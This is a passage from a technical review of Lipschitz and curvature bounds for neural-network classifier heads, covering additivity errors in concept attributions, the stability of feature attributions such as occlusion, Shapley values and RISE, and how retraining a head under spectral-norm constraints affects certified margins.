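Singla and Feizi derive the first three limits. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid s, so its second derivative is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = ½. The second derivative of tanh is −2t(1 − t²), where t is the output of tanh, and its magnitude is largest at t = ±1/√3. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) gives the GELU limit. The second derivative of GELU, (2 − t²)q(t) as derived earlier, is largest at zero, where it equals 2q(0) ≈ 0.798.

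Softplus and tanh both have a largest slope of 1, so they give the same product bound on L, but the bound on M is about three times as large for tanh.

Singla and Feizi also give a tighter bound that uses the signs of the output weights. The second derivative of softplus is never negative, so neurons with positive output weights can only bend the output upwards and those with negative weights only downwards. We can therefore bound the curvature from each group separately and take the larger bound. For softplus(t) − softplus(t − 10), the simple formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, while the separate bounds are both 0.25, almost the true maximum curvature.

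Singla and Feizi tested how loose the simple formula is by comparing their bound with the largest curvature they found on test images. They used sigmoid classifiers of handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and averaged the results over pairs of classes.

| Hidden layers | Curvature found | Bound | Ratio | Ratio with curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 | 1.9 |
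| 2 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 | 6.1 |

The true maximum curvature may be higher than the curvature found, so the ratios are upper limits on the looseness. The last column is for networks trained with the bound added to the loss as a penalty. With one hidden layer, the penalty cut the bound from 72 to 5.5 and lowered accuracy only from 98.77% to 98.57%. A head that someone else has already trained won't have had this penalty, so a factor of about ten is the more relevant figure.

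If the decoder is nonlinear too, we need to combine the constants of both parts. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does this for composed functions in general. For γ = g(D(v)), the chain rule gives

M ≤ M_g L_D² + L_g M_D,

where L_g and L_D are the Lipschitz constants of the head and the decoder, and M_g and M_D are those of their derivatives. A linear decoder has M_D = 0 and a linear head has M_g = 0, so in either case one term disappears.

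### Why ReLU has no finite M

The function max(0, t) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. Points on either side of zero can be as close as we like while the slopes there differ by 1, so the slope has no finite Lipschitz constant M.

We can also see this by approximating ReLU with smooth functions. The softplus ln(1 + e^(βt))/β approaches ReLU as its sharpness β grows. Its second derivative is βs(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid of βt, and has a maximum of β/4. This maximum grows without bound as β does, although the slope never exceeds 1.

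Some ReLU networks have a finite M because their kinks cancel. For example, max(0, t) − max(0, −t) equals t, which has M = 0. The bound also holds if no neuron switches on or off between the points that the rules compare, since γ is then affine there. Trained networks rarely meet either condition.

The Lipschitz constant still gives a cruder limit on the additivity error. As in the three-norm bound, we can split each ReLU into t/2 and |t|/2. The t/2 parts form an affine function, whose contributions sum exactly, so only the |t|/2 parts cause an error. If the decoded head is w · φ(Av + a), the |t|/2 parts have a Lipschitz constant of at most R = ½‖w‖‖A‖. Removing all concepts changes their output by at most R‖C(x)‖, and inserting or occluding one concept changes it by at most R times the length of that concept's coefficients. By adding these limits, we get

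additivity error for one image ≤ R (1 + √k) ‖C(x)‖

for insertion and occlusion with k concepts. For gradient times input, 2R‖C(x)‖ is enough.

For γ(v) = max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the output is 1 and the baseline is 0. The contributions sum to 0 under insertion and to 2 under occlusion and gradient times input, so the error is 1 for all three rules. Here R is 0.71, so the limit is 2.41 for insertion and occlusion and 2 for gradient times input. This limit grows linearly with the coefficients, not quadratically. It also covers softplus and tanh, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, so for them we can compute both limits and keep the smaller one.

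### The nonlinear decoder on ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues tested the curvature bound on the only method in their experiment that has a nonlinear decoder. The decoder passes the k coefficients through 4k ReLU neurons and then a linear layer that produces the latent vector. The head is linear, so the decoded head is a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

They estimated M by sampling pairs of nearby coefficient vectors and taking the largest ratio of gradient change to distance. As they point out, sampling gives a lower bound on the true constant, so their curvature bound is an estimate, not a certificate. ReLU makes this worse because there is generally no finite M. In the example max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 1), pairs on the same side of the kink give M = 0, which would imply an additivity error of zero. Two points 0.01 apart on opposite sides of the kink can give M = 141, and two points 0.0001 apart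 can give M = 14,142.

The table shows the estimated bound on ATE, which is FE plus the curvature term, and the measured additivity errors. All figures are for the score of the predicted class, averaged over three seeds.

| Cut | Concepts | Estimated bound | Insertion | Occlusion | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 5 | 2,281 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
| Before averaging | 25 | 2,381 | 2.34 | 2.92 | 0.06 |
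| Before averaging | 50 | 2,749 | 3.49 | 4.20 | 0.06 |
| Before last layer | 5 | 2,593 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Before last layer | 25 | 1,909 | 1.70 | 3.32 | 0.13 |
| Before last layer | 50 | 1,726 | 2.40 | 4.46 | 0.09 |

The measured ATE was 0.001 to 0.004 times the estimated bound. The bound varied by up to 40% between seeds, while the additivity error varied by at most 0.4. A limit of 1,700 on the error of a class score is too large to be useful, and a valid limit would be even larger, if one exists.

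The network's ReLU structure may explain why gradient times input was nearly additive in every case. A ReLU network without biases has γ(v) = ∇γ(v) · v, so the rule would be exact. With biases, the error depends only on the biases of the neurons that switch between zero and C(x), and these biases may have been small or largely cancelled out. The curvature bound doesn't use this structure.

Using more concepts improved fidelity but not always the attributions. As k grew, FE on the predicted class's score fell, but the ATE of insertion stayed nearly constant because its additivity error rose. Occlusion had an ATE below FE because its additivity error partly cancelled the fidelity error. Its contributions were meant to describe the rebuilt model, but their sum was closer to the original score than the rebuilt model's output was.

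For insertion or occlusion, measuring the additivity error directly takes only k + 2 runs of the decoded head per image, so a bound would mainly help with coefficients we haven't seen yet.

### Measuring curvature where it matters

A single M has to be large enough for the place where the gradient changes fastest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead measured curvature along the change they were studying. They worked on language models, where researchers replace one internal activation with its value on another input and record the effect on the output. To save time, researchers often estimate this effect as the gradient times the change δ, an estimate closely related to gradient times input.

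The error of this estimate is ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Computing δᵀHδ takes one extra backward pass through the network. Adding ½δᵀHδ as a correction at each of five steps along the change reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction can't help a pure ReLU network, because the network's second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks.

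Zhang and Wang also bounded the remainder, using a constant that they estimated from three points along the change. This bound held in 82% of the cases they tested in GPT-2, with a median slack of 3.4 times, and in 95% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median slack of 7.6 times. It is much tighter than the curvature bound in the ResNet-50 experiment, although it limits a different error. It failed in the remaining cases, which can happen because the constant is sampled rather than proven.

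Some explanations involve jumps as well as curvature. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied how setting one concept to zero changes the concept coefficients at the next layer of a language model. The sparse autoencoders kept only the highest-scoring concepts, so a tiny change in a score could make a coefficient jump from zero to a large value, which means that such coefficients have no Lipschitz constant.

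Zeroing one concept changed which concepts the next layer kept in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair of layers in the small model Pythia-70M, a gradient-based prediction that ignored these changes had a median relative error of 0.739. Using the predicted scores to choose the concepts again reduced the error to 0.121. Li proved that the corrected prediction is exact if the layers in between are affine, so the remaining error comes from their curvature. The three rules of Kůr and colleagues avoid the problem because they start from coefficients the encoder has already computed.

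### What remains of the fidelity guarantee

The guarantee FE ≤ L × RE still holds when the decoder is nonlinear, and also when the head has a hidden layer, with an upper bound in place of L. For a smooth head with one hidden layer and a linear decoder, we can then limit the total error of the contributions using only the weights, the coefficients and RE:

ATE ≤ (bound on L) × RE + (bound on M) × √(mean of ‖C(x)‖⁴).

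Nobody appears to have measured how tight the bound FE ≤ L × RE is for a head with a hidden layer. Kůr and colleagues tested only linear heads. The exact formula for FE from the previous section doesn't apply to nonlinear heads, because the effect of an error on them also depends on z.

Related work on nonlinear heads measures the change in output directly. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) feeds a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions through the remaining layers of a language model and averages the absolute change in loss, without using a Lipschitz constant. The KL limit that Bhusal and colleagues use also applies to nonlinear heads, but using it also requires running the head.

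The tightness ratio would be easy to measure for a shallow head. Running the head once on each original and rebuilt latent vector gives FE, and the only other quantities needed are RE and an upper bound on L computed from the weights.

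## Does a bound on the head make feature attributions stable?

A feature attribution is stable if similar inputs get similar scores. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) traces the usual measure to a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The measure compares an input x with every nearby input x′ that has the same predicted class. For each x′, it divides the distance between the two attribution vectors by the distance between the two inputs. The largest of these ratios is a local Lipschitz constant of the explanation.

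If the features are the entries of the latent vector z, we can get a Lipschitz constant from the head's weights. If the features are pixels, we also need a bound on the encoder.

### Gradient times input on a linear head

For the score of class i, gradient times input gives latent entry j the attribution wᵢⱼzⱼ. If z changes by δ, this attribution changes by wᵢⱼδⱼ. Squaring and adding over all entries gives

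‖change in attributions‖ ≤ (largest |wᵢⱼ| in row i) × ‖δ‖,

with equality when δ lies along the entry that has the largest weight. So the exact constant is the largest absolute weight, not the spectral norm. For the head with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), the attributions for the first score are 3z₁ and z₂, and the constant is 3. The row's length is 3.16 and the spectral norm is 4.24.

The difference can be much larger. If a row has 2,048 weights of 0.01 each, the score's Lipschitz constant is 0.45, but the attributions' is 0.01. Small changes in many attributions add up in the score, while the attribution vector changes little.

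The same constant applies to occlusion and Shapley values on a linear head when both methods replace missing entries with fixed values r, because both then give wᵢⱼ(zⱼ − rⱼ). For concept explanations with a linear decoder, we use the decoded slopes instead of the weights. In the earlier example with the decoded gap v_A + 3v_B, the contributions change by at most 3 times as much as the concept coefficients do.

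The plain gradient of a linear head is the row wᵢ for every image, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. This makes it perfectly stable, but it can't be used to distinguish one image from another.

With a hidden layer, the stability of gradient-based attributions also depends on the model's curvature, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows for a model with a single neuron. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the input. For a variant of this method, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) bounds one part of the change in attributions by (L + ½MD) times the change in the input. D is the distance from the baseline, and M is the curvature constant, which ReLU networks generally lack. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Lipschitz stability as an axiom that raw gradients do not satisfy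 in practice.

### Attributions that remove features

Occlusion and Shapley values need no gradients, only the model's outputs with some features missing. A bound on L is therefore enough for them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved this for a model with one output and d features:

1. Replacing missing features with fixed values, or averaging over values drawn from the data, does not increase the Lipschitz constant.
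2. Each attribution is a weighted average of differences between an output with the feature and an output without it. Both outputs move by at most L‖δ‖, so the attribution moves by at most 2L‖δ‖.
3. There are d attributions, so the whole vector moves by at most

2√d × L × ‖δ‖.

RISE, a method that averages the output over random subsets containing the feature, subtracts nothing, so its constant is √d × L.

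The replacement values can also depend on the features that remain. The proof then requires a limit T on how fast the distribution of the replacement values changes, and L becomes L + 2BT, where B is the largest absolute output. For Gaussian data with two perfectly correlated features, the paper's formula for T is infinite.

For a linear head, the exact constant for occlusion and Shapley values is the largest absolute weight, whereas this bound uses the Euclidean length of the weight row. With 2,048 latent entries, the bound ranges from 91 times the exact constant when a single weight dominates to 4,096 times when all weights are equally large.

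For the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but weights all subsets equally, combining two of the paper's lemmas gives a much better bound. The attributions are a matrix times the vector of outputs for all 2ᵈ subsets, and this matrix has spectral norm 2^(1−d/2). If the features change by δ, the output for each subset moves by at most L times the length of the change in that subset's features. Every feature belongs to half of the subsets, so the vector of outputs moves by at most 2^((d−1)/2) × L‖δ‖. Multiplying this by the spectral norm shows that the attributions move by at most √2 × L‖δ‖, a bound that does not grow with the number of features.

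Lin and colleagues tested their bound on logistic regression, a linear head with a sigmoid, for which L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector. They trained the classifier on 500 synthetic examples with four features, then compared Shapley values before and after random input changes of length up to 2. The bound always held. When they multiplied the coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest measured changes in Shapley values grew in proportion, as the theory predicts.

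The bound was still weak over much of that range. The data came from a model with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1), for which L is 1.48 and the bound is 5.9 × ‖δ‖. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two vectors of four Shapley values cannot differ by more than 4. The bound therefore adds information only when ‖δ‖ is less than about 0.68.

For neural networks, Lin and colleagues used weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, instead of computing L. They chose it because the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is an upper bound on L. On a wine-quality dataset and three image datasets, attributions changed less in networks with more weight decay. This supports the link between smoother models and steadier attributions, but it doesn't test the bound itself. Strong weight decay also lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50. The paper calls its bounds "overly conservative"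 in many cases because they rely on global constants.

### Stability for most pairs of inputs

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold even for pairs of inputs that may never occur. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines a weaker property called astuteness, which is the probability that two random data points within distance r of each other have attributions at most C times as far apart as the points.

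The model meets the corresponding condition if its outputs satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with constant L for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, then has an astuteness of at least 1 − β with C = 2√d × L, where β is at least α. The size of β depends on how the model behaves on inputs with missing features, which may differ greatly from the data.

Khan and colleagues state that occlusion needs no such extra assumption, but it too evaluates the model on inputs with a missing feature. Suppose no feature is ever zero in the data, and the model is constant on the data but steep wherever a feature is zero. The condition then holds with a tiny L and α = 0, yet the occlusion scores can change rapidly.

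To estimate L, they sampled pairs of data points and recorded how often the inequality held for each candidate value, so the resulting bound is a prediction rather than a certificate. They compared it with the measured astuteness for 84 combinations of dataset, classifier and explainer. The measured value was always higher, and the gap, averaged over a range of C, ran from 0.003 to 0.761. For linear classifiers it ran from 0.017 to 0.474, so it was not reliably small even for them.

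The bounds also rank the explainers wrongly. The constant for RISE is half the constant for SHAP, but RISE was consistently the least stable of the three explainers that Khan and colleagues tested. A linear model illustrates how this can happen. If RISE keeps each feature with probability ½ and sets the others to zero, a feature's score includes half of every other feature's contribution. A change δ along the weight vector w then moves every score by at least ½‖w‖‖δ‖. With 2,048 features, the vector of scores moves by at least 22.6‖w‖‖δ‖, while the vector of Shapley values moves by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖.

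### Bounds that some model attains

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give a more general bound. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, and the explainer that maps its output to attributions has Lipschitz constant L_E, then the attributions change by at most L_E × L × ‖δ‖ when the input changes by δ. They prove that this bound can be attained with a one-input model, f(x) = Lx, and an explainer that multiplies the output by L_E, because both steps then stretch every change by the maximum amount.

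So no smaller constant would be valid for every model and explainer of this kind. But a one-dimensional example can change in only one direction, so it can't show how loose the bound is when there are thousands of directions.

The assumption about the explainer is also restrictive, because it requires the attributions to depend on the input only through the model's output. Gradient times input does not meet this requirement. For the score 3z₁ + z₂, the latent vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) both give 3, but their attributions are (3, 0) and (0, 3).

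The factor 2√d for occlusion is nearly attainable too. Suppose that a small change δ, spread evenly over all features, raises the model's output by L‖δ‖ when every feature is present and lowers it by almost L‖δ‖ when any one feature is missing. Each of the d attributions then rises by almost 2L‖δ‖. A function with Lipschitz constant L can behave this way if removing a feature moves the input much farther than δ does, because the function's slopes at the two inputs can then have opposite signs. A linear head has the same slope everywhere, so it can't behave this way.

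A small Lipschitz constant does not show that an explanation is good. Sengupta and colleagues included an explainer that always returns the same scores, which makes it perfectly stable. A linear model trained on that explainer's top-ranked features explained almost none of the variation in the target (R² ≈ 0), while one trained on features chosen by gradient times input explained 87%.

### Changes in the image

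The head's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in the latent vector z. To limit the output change for a given change in the image, we must multiply it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much z can change.

Agarwal and colleagues separate these steps with three measures of instability. Each is the largest ratio, over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, of the percentage change in the attributions to another change:

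- For relative input stability, it is the percentage change in the input.
- For relative representation stability, it is the percentage change in the latent vector.
- For relative output stability, it is the change in the logits.

Higher values mean less stable attributions. If L₁ is the constant of the encoder and L₂ that of the head, and we compute percentages from the lengths of whole vectors, then

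input instability ≤ L₁ × (‖x‖ / ‖z‖) × representation instability,

representation instability ≤ L₂ × ‖z‖ × output instability.

The head's constant appears only in the second inequality. It doesn't limit the instability on its own, because the attributions may change a lot while the logits hardly move, which makes the output instability large.

The factor ‖z‖ / ‖x‖ in the paper's first inequality is inverted. It should be ‖x‖ / ‖z‖ to agree with the preceding line of the proof. For an encoder z = 0.1x, percentage changes in x and z are identical, so the two instabilities are equal. The correct factor gives 0.1 × 10 = 1, while the printed one gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and wrongly implies that the input instability is a hundred times smaller. The paper also computes percentages entry by entry, which can require an even larger factor because a latent entry near zero can have a very large percentage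 change.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the first inequality on networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, using 100 test points with 50 perturbations each. They took z before the ReLU, so L₁ is the spectral norm of the first weight matrix when distances are Euclidean. The bound held for all seven explanation methods and was on average 233% above the measured value on an income dataset. But if they used the printed factor, this result is weak evidence about the correct bound.

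Their encoder had a single layer. For a deep encoder such as a full ResNet-50, the product bound is far too loose, so the head's Lipschitz constant helps mainly when we can limit the latent change in some other way.

Concept explanations also depend on a concept encoder. If the encoder's coefficients can jump, as with the sparse autoencoders that Li studied, no bound on the head can make the contributions stable.

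### Guarantees that do not use the weights

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, avoid the problem by changing the model. They also define stability differently. The explanation selects a set of features that is enough to give the same prediction when all other features are set to zero. It is stable with radius r if adding back up to r more features never changes the predicted class.

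Their method, multiplicative smoothing, runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the probabilities. Each mask keeps a feature with probability λ. Compare two selections that differ in k features. The masked copies differ only if the random mask keeps at least one of those k features, which happens with probability at most λk. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the averaged output changes by at most λk. The smoothed classifier therefore has Lipschitz constant λ with respect to the selection, counted in features, whatever the weights are. The certified radius is

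(highest probability − second-highest probability) / (2λ).

With λ = ¼ and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the radius is 1.7, so adding any one feature can't change the predicted class. Even a perfectly confident classifier can't have a radius above 1/(2λ), which is 2 here. When λ is above ½, the radius is always less than 1, so there is no guarantee for adding even one feature.

The proof allows the masking of one feature to depend on the masking of others. Xue and colleagues use this to build a set of only 64 masks, so 64 runs of the classifier give the exact average. If n features were masked independently, the exact average would take 2ⁿ runs.

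Xue and colleagues divided ImageNet images into 64 patches. At λ = ⅛ the certificate can cover at most 4 of them, but a search for harmful additions suggested that the prediction often survived changes to as much as half of the image. They call their certified analysis "quite conservative". Smoothing also lowers accuracy, especially for a ResNet-50, because the classifier sees less of each image.

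Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, see two weaknesses in these certificates. They apply to the smoothed classifier instead of the original one, and they use a global constant to make claims about small local changes. Jin and colleagues therefore estimate the stability rate, the share of all ways to add up to r features that keep the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing

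N ≥ ln(2/p) / (2ε²)

random additions gives an estimate within ε of the true rate, except with probability p. For ε = p = 0.1, this takes 150 runs of the classifier, regardless of the number of features, and it works for any classifier. The guarantees stayed informative at radii where those from smoothing had become empty. They also separated the explanation methods on image classifiers, where LIME and SHAP selected more stable sets of features than gradient-based methods did.

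The certificate no longer covers the worst case. If 59 random additions all keep the prediction, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. But suppose the explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, and exactly one of the other 147 changes the prediction when added. If we add one patch at a time (r = 1), a sample of 59 additions misses that patch about two times in three.

Mild smoothing can still help. In a simplified setting, Jin and colleagues proved that smoothing with parameter λ raises their lower bound on the stability rate from 1 − q to 1 − λq. With λ = ½, a bound of 0.70 becomes 0.85.

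Finding the exact stability radius for a linear head requires no smoothing or sampling if the features are latent entries. Each entry contributes a fixed amount to the gap between the predicted class and a rival, so the worst r entries to add are those with the r most negative contributions. Suppose the selected entries give a gap of 2 and the others would contribute −1.2, −0.9, −0.3 and 0.6. Adding any one entry leaves a gap of at least 0.8, but adding the two worst gives −0.1 and changes the prediction, so the exact radius against this rival is 1. The exact radius for the image is the smallest radius over all rivals.

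## Does retraining the head with a smaller constant strengthen the guarantee?

Retraining strengthens the guarantee only if it increases the ratio of the margins to the Lipschitz constant. Shrinking the weights lowers the constant without increasing this ratio. Training under a limit on the spectral norm can increase it, but the guarantee then applies to the new head, not the one it replaced.

### Rescaling changes nothing

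Take the head with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) again, and divide all its weights by 10.

| | Original head | Weights divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 4.24 | 0.424 |
| Limit on FE when RE = 0.5 | 2.12 | 0.212 |
| Scores at z = (1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Margin | 2 | 0.2 |
| Exact radius | 1 | 1 |
| Radius from the √2 rule | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

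The limit on the fidelity error is ten times smaller, but the scores are also ten times closer together, so the radius, the largest latent error guaranteed to leave the prediction unchanged, stays the same. The limit on the change in the probabilities also falls, but only because the head has become less confident about everything.

We can also shrink the head's constant L by moving scale into the encoder. If the encoder multiplies every latent vector by 10 and the head divides its weights by 10, the class scores don't change. L falls from 4.24 to 0.424, but RE rises from 0.5 to 5, provided that the concept method scales with its input, as PCA and k-means do. L × RE stays at 2.12, so a small L or a small RE means little on its own when we compare two networks.

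Multiplying the latent entries by different factors does change L × RE. If we multiply only z₁ by 3 and divide the first column of W by 3, the rows of W become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both singular values are √2. For autoencoder A from the earlier comparison, RE rises from 0.5 to 0.57, but the limit on FE falls from 2.12 to 0.81, which equals its FE. This needs no retraining. The limit falls because each latent error is now scaled by its effect on the scores, which makes the new RE proportional to FE.

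### What a constraint during training changes

Two heads with the same spectral norm can have very different radii. Suppose an image from class 1 has latent vector (2, 0.5) and an image from class 2 has latent vector (−2, −0.5).

- Head P has rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). It uses only the second latent entry. The margin for both images is 1 and the row difference has length 2, so the radius is 0.5.
- Head Q has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). It uses only the first entry. The margin is 4 and the row difference again has length 2, so the radius is 2.

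Both spectral norms are √2, and both heads classify the two images correctly.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(probability of the correct class). For head P the loss is 0.313. Without a constraint, training can cut it to 0.0025 by multiplying the weights by 6, which leaves the radius at 0.5. If the spectral norm has to stay at √2, training can't scale up the weights this way, but turning P into Q still lowers the loss to 0.018 and quadruples the radius. Unconstrained training may also find Q, but it gains less from doing so because scaling the weights already lowers the loss.

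The encoder limits how much retraining the head can strengthen the guarantee. Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) give a short proof in *CANDOR*, a study of frozen medical image encoders. Suppose that the score gap is at least m for one image and at most −m for an image of the other class. The gap then changes by at least 2m between their latent vectors, so 2m is at most L times the distance between them. The radius that L certifies, m/L, is then at most half that distance. Here the distance is 4.12, so no head can give both images a radius above 2.06, and Q is already close to that limit.

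The ceiling holds for every head on the frozen encoder, however many layers it has. If latent vectors have length 1 and two images from opposite classes have a cosine similarity of 0.95, m/L is at most 0.16. A head can still classify both images correctly, because their latent vectors differ, but only with a small radius.

### How to train under the constraint

Brau and colleagues sort the methods into three groups:

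1. A penalty in the loss can push WᵀW towards the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the result is only near the target.
2. A formula can turn unconstrained parameters into a matrix with norm at most 1. Spectral normalisation is the simplest example. The head computes its scores with W/‖W‖, while the optimiser updates W.
3. The optimiser can move only among orthogonal matrices, so that every step ends on a matrix with norm 1.

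For a head with one hidden layer, spectral normalisation divides each of the two weight matrices by its spectral norm, which makes the product bound equal to 1 for ReLU. In practice, training code divides by power-iteration estimates of the norms, so the finished head still needs a rigorous upper bound.

We have to divide the weights by their spectral norms during training, because normalising a finished linear head only rescales it. The same is true of a ReLU head if we rescale its biases to match, since max(0, ct) = c · max(0, t) for positive c. Division also leaves the ratios between a matrix's singular values unchanged. For example, diag(2, 1) becomes diag(1, 0.5), whereas an orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally.

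A norm limit doesn't guarantee large margins either. Brau and colleagues warn that a constrained network's certificates can be correct but close to zero, and they recommend a loss that rewards margins. A common one subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature before the softmax. A typical offset for a target radius ε is √2 × L × ε. Higher temperatures raise the share of images certified at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy.

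A very low temperature nearly cancels the constraint because it has the same effect on the loss as scaling up the head. A head with norm 1 and t = 0.1 has the same loss as the same head scaled to norm 10 with t = 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports this effect with the opposite convention, in which a high temperature favours accuracy. Its most accurate Lipschitz-constrained network made decisions too brittle to certify at useful radii.

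### Evidence from trained networks

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two fully connected networks that both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The Lipschitz bound, measured with root-mean-square norms, was 15.2 for the network trained with a limit on its singular values and 7,618.8 for the other. By the scaling argument, this 500-fold difference doesn't show how much more robust the constrained network is. An attack on 2,000 test images gives better evidence, since it needed larger changes to fool the constrained network.

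Two studies from 2026 are specifically about heads. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, trained heads on the 2,048 latent entries of a frozen ResNet for CIFAR-10. Their dense head has 32 hidden neurons. Their circulant head has 2,048, but each row of its first matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, so the matrix has only 2,048 free weights.

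The spectral norm of a circulant matrix is the largest absolute value in the discrete Fourier transform of its first row. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the transform has values 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the norm is 3. This formula gives the exact norm without iteration.

| | Dense head | Circulant head |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 65,856 | 22,528 |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 0.098 | 0.136 |
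| Calibration error | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Product bound | about 5,200 | about 200 |

The circulant head also had larger certified radii in the latent space, so its smaller bound did not come only from scaling down the outputs. The paper shows the radii only as histograms. The 26-fold gap between the bounds would make the radii 26 times larger only if the margins were equal. The comparison also does not separate two possible causes of the gap, since the dense head may be steeper or its product bound may be looser.

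Neither head was trained under a norm limit. The heads are Bayesian, so they learn a probability distribution for each weight, and training penalises distributions that differ from a chosen starting distribution, the prior. Margaryan and Hamelryck prove that large norms are very unlikely under their prior for circulant layers. If the prior variances are at most 1, for example, the norm of a layer with 1,025 Fourier coefficients has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 4.6. This bound applies before training, and the norm of the trained weights can exceed it. Each certificate also covers only one random draw of the weights, while the final prediction averages over many draws. Margaryan and Hamelryck call the certificates diagnostics, not robustness guarantees.

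In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer with two spectrally normalised Bayesian layers and a ReLU between them. They divided both the mean and the spread of each layer's weights by the same estimated norm. They averaged accuracy over four medical and industrial image datasets, once with clean training labels and once with 15% of the training images relabelled as a similar-looking class.

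| Head | Clean labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer head | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Bayesian, no normalisation | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Bayesian, spectral normalisation | 97.7% | 91.2% |

Normalisation did not reduce accuracy compared with the same head without it. Its advantage with wrong labels was half a percentage point, but results varied by about three points between runs and datasets, so the study doesn't establish a gain.

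Schäfer and colleagues call the new head approximately 1-Lipschitz, but even that overstates the constraint. A normal distribution is still unbounded after division by a fixed number, so some draws of the weights can exceed the limit. They report no certified radii. On images corrupted by noise and blur, the standard transformer lost about 18% of its accuracy and the Bayesian heads about 27%, with or without normalisation. Constraining the head can't limit how far a corrupted image moves the latent vector.

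### What norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot do

Limiting the norm of a linear head does not rule out any decision rule, because every linear head is a scaled copy of one with norm 1. The limit also does not change which predictions a ReLU head with a hidden layer can make, but it restricts how large the margins can be.

Limiting both weight matrices of a ReLU head to norm at most 1 rules out some functions with Lipschitz constant 1, such as |t|. A head with one input and one output can have different slopes for large positive t and large negative t. Under this limit, the absolute values of the two slopes add up to at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The closest the head can get to |t| is therefore |t|/2.

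Suppose the head should separate both t = 2 and t = −2 from t = 0. The function |t| − 1 has a gap of 1 at the two outer points and −1 at zero. With L = 1, it certifies a radius of 1 at all three. The best constrained head is half of this function, so it certifies a radius of only 0.5, although the true radius is still 1. This is the product bound's slack from earlier, where the same head had a tightness ratio of 0.5. The slack remains when the norms are constrained, but it now appears as smaller margins.

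*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) summarises two general results. Huster and colleagues showed that norm-constrained ReLU networks can't represent |t|. Anil and colleagues extended this to all non-decreasing activations, showing that such networks can't exactly represent any nonlinear function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Representing such a function requires every layer to preserve the gradient's length, but a nonlinear, non-decreasing activation must have a slope below 1 somewhere.

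Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger limit for errors measured by their largest entry (the ∞-norm). No norm-constrained network with entry-by-entry activations can approximate the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below ½ − 1/(2d). For large d, even the best such network is hardly better than always answering ½, which has a worst-case error of ½.

This second limit doesn't carry over to spectral norms. In the Euclidean norm, the activation |t| is enough to compute the maximum of two numbers a and b from a bounded range:

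max(a, b) = (u + |v|) / √2, with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The map from (a, b) to (u, v) is a rotation and reflection, so its norm is 1, and the output weights (1/√2, 1/√2) also have length 1. Adding a large bias to u keeps it positive, so |t| leaves it unchanged, and the output bias removes the shift.

Certifiable networks now use several replacements for the plain ReLU layer:

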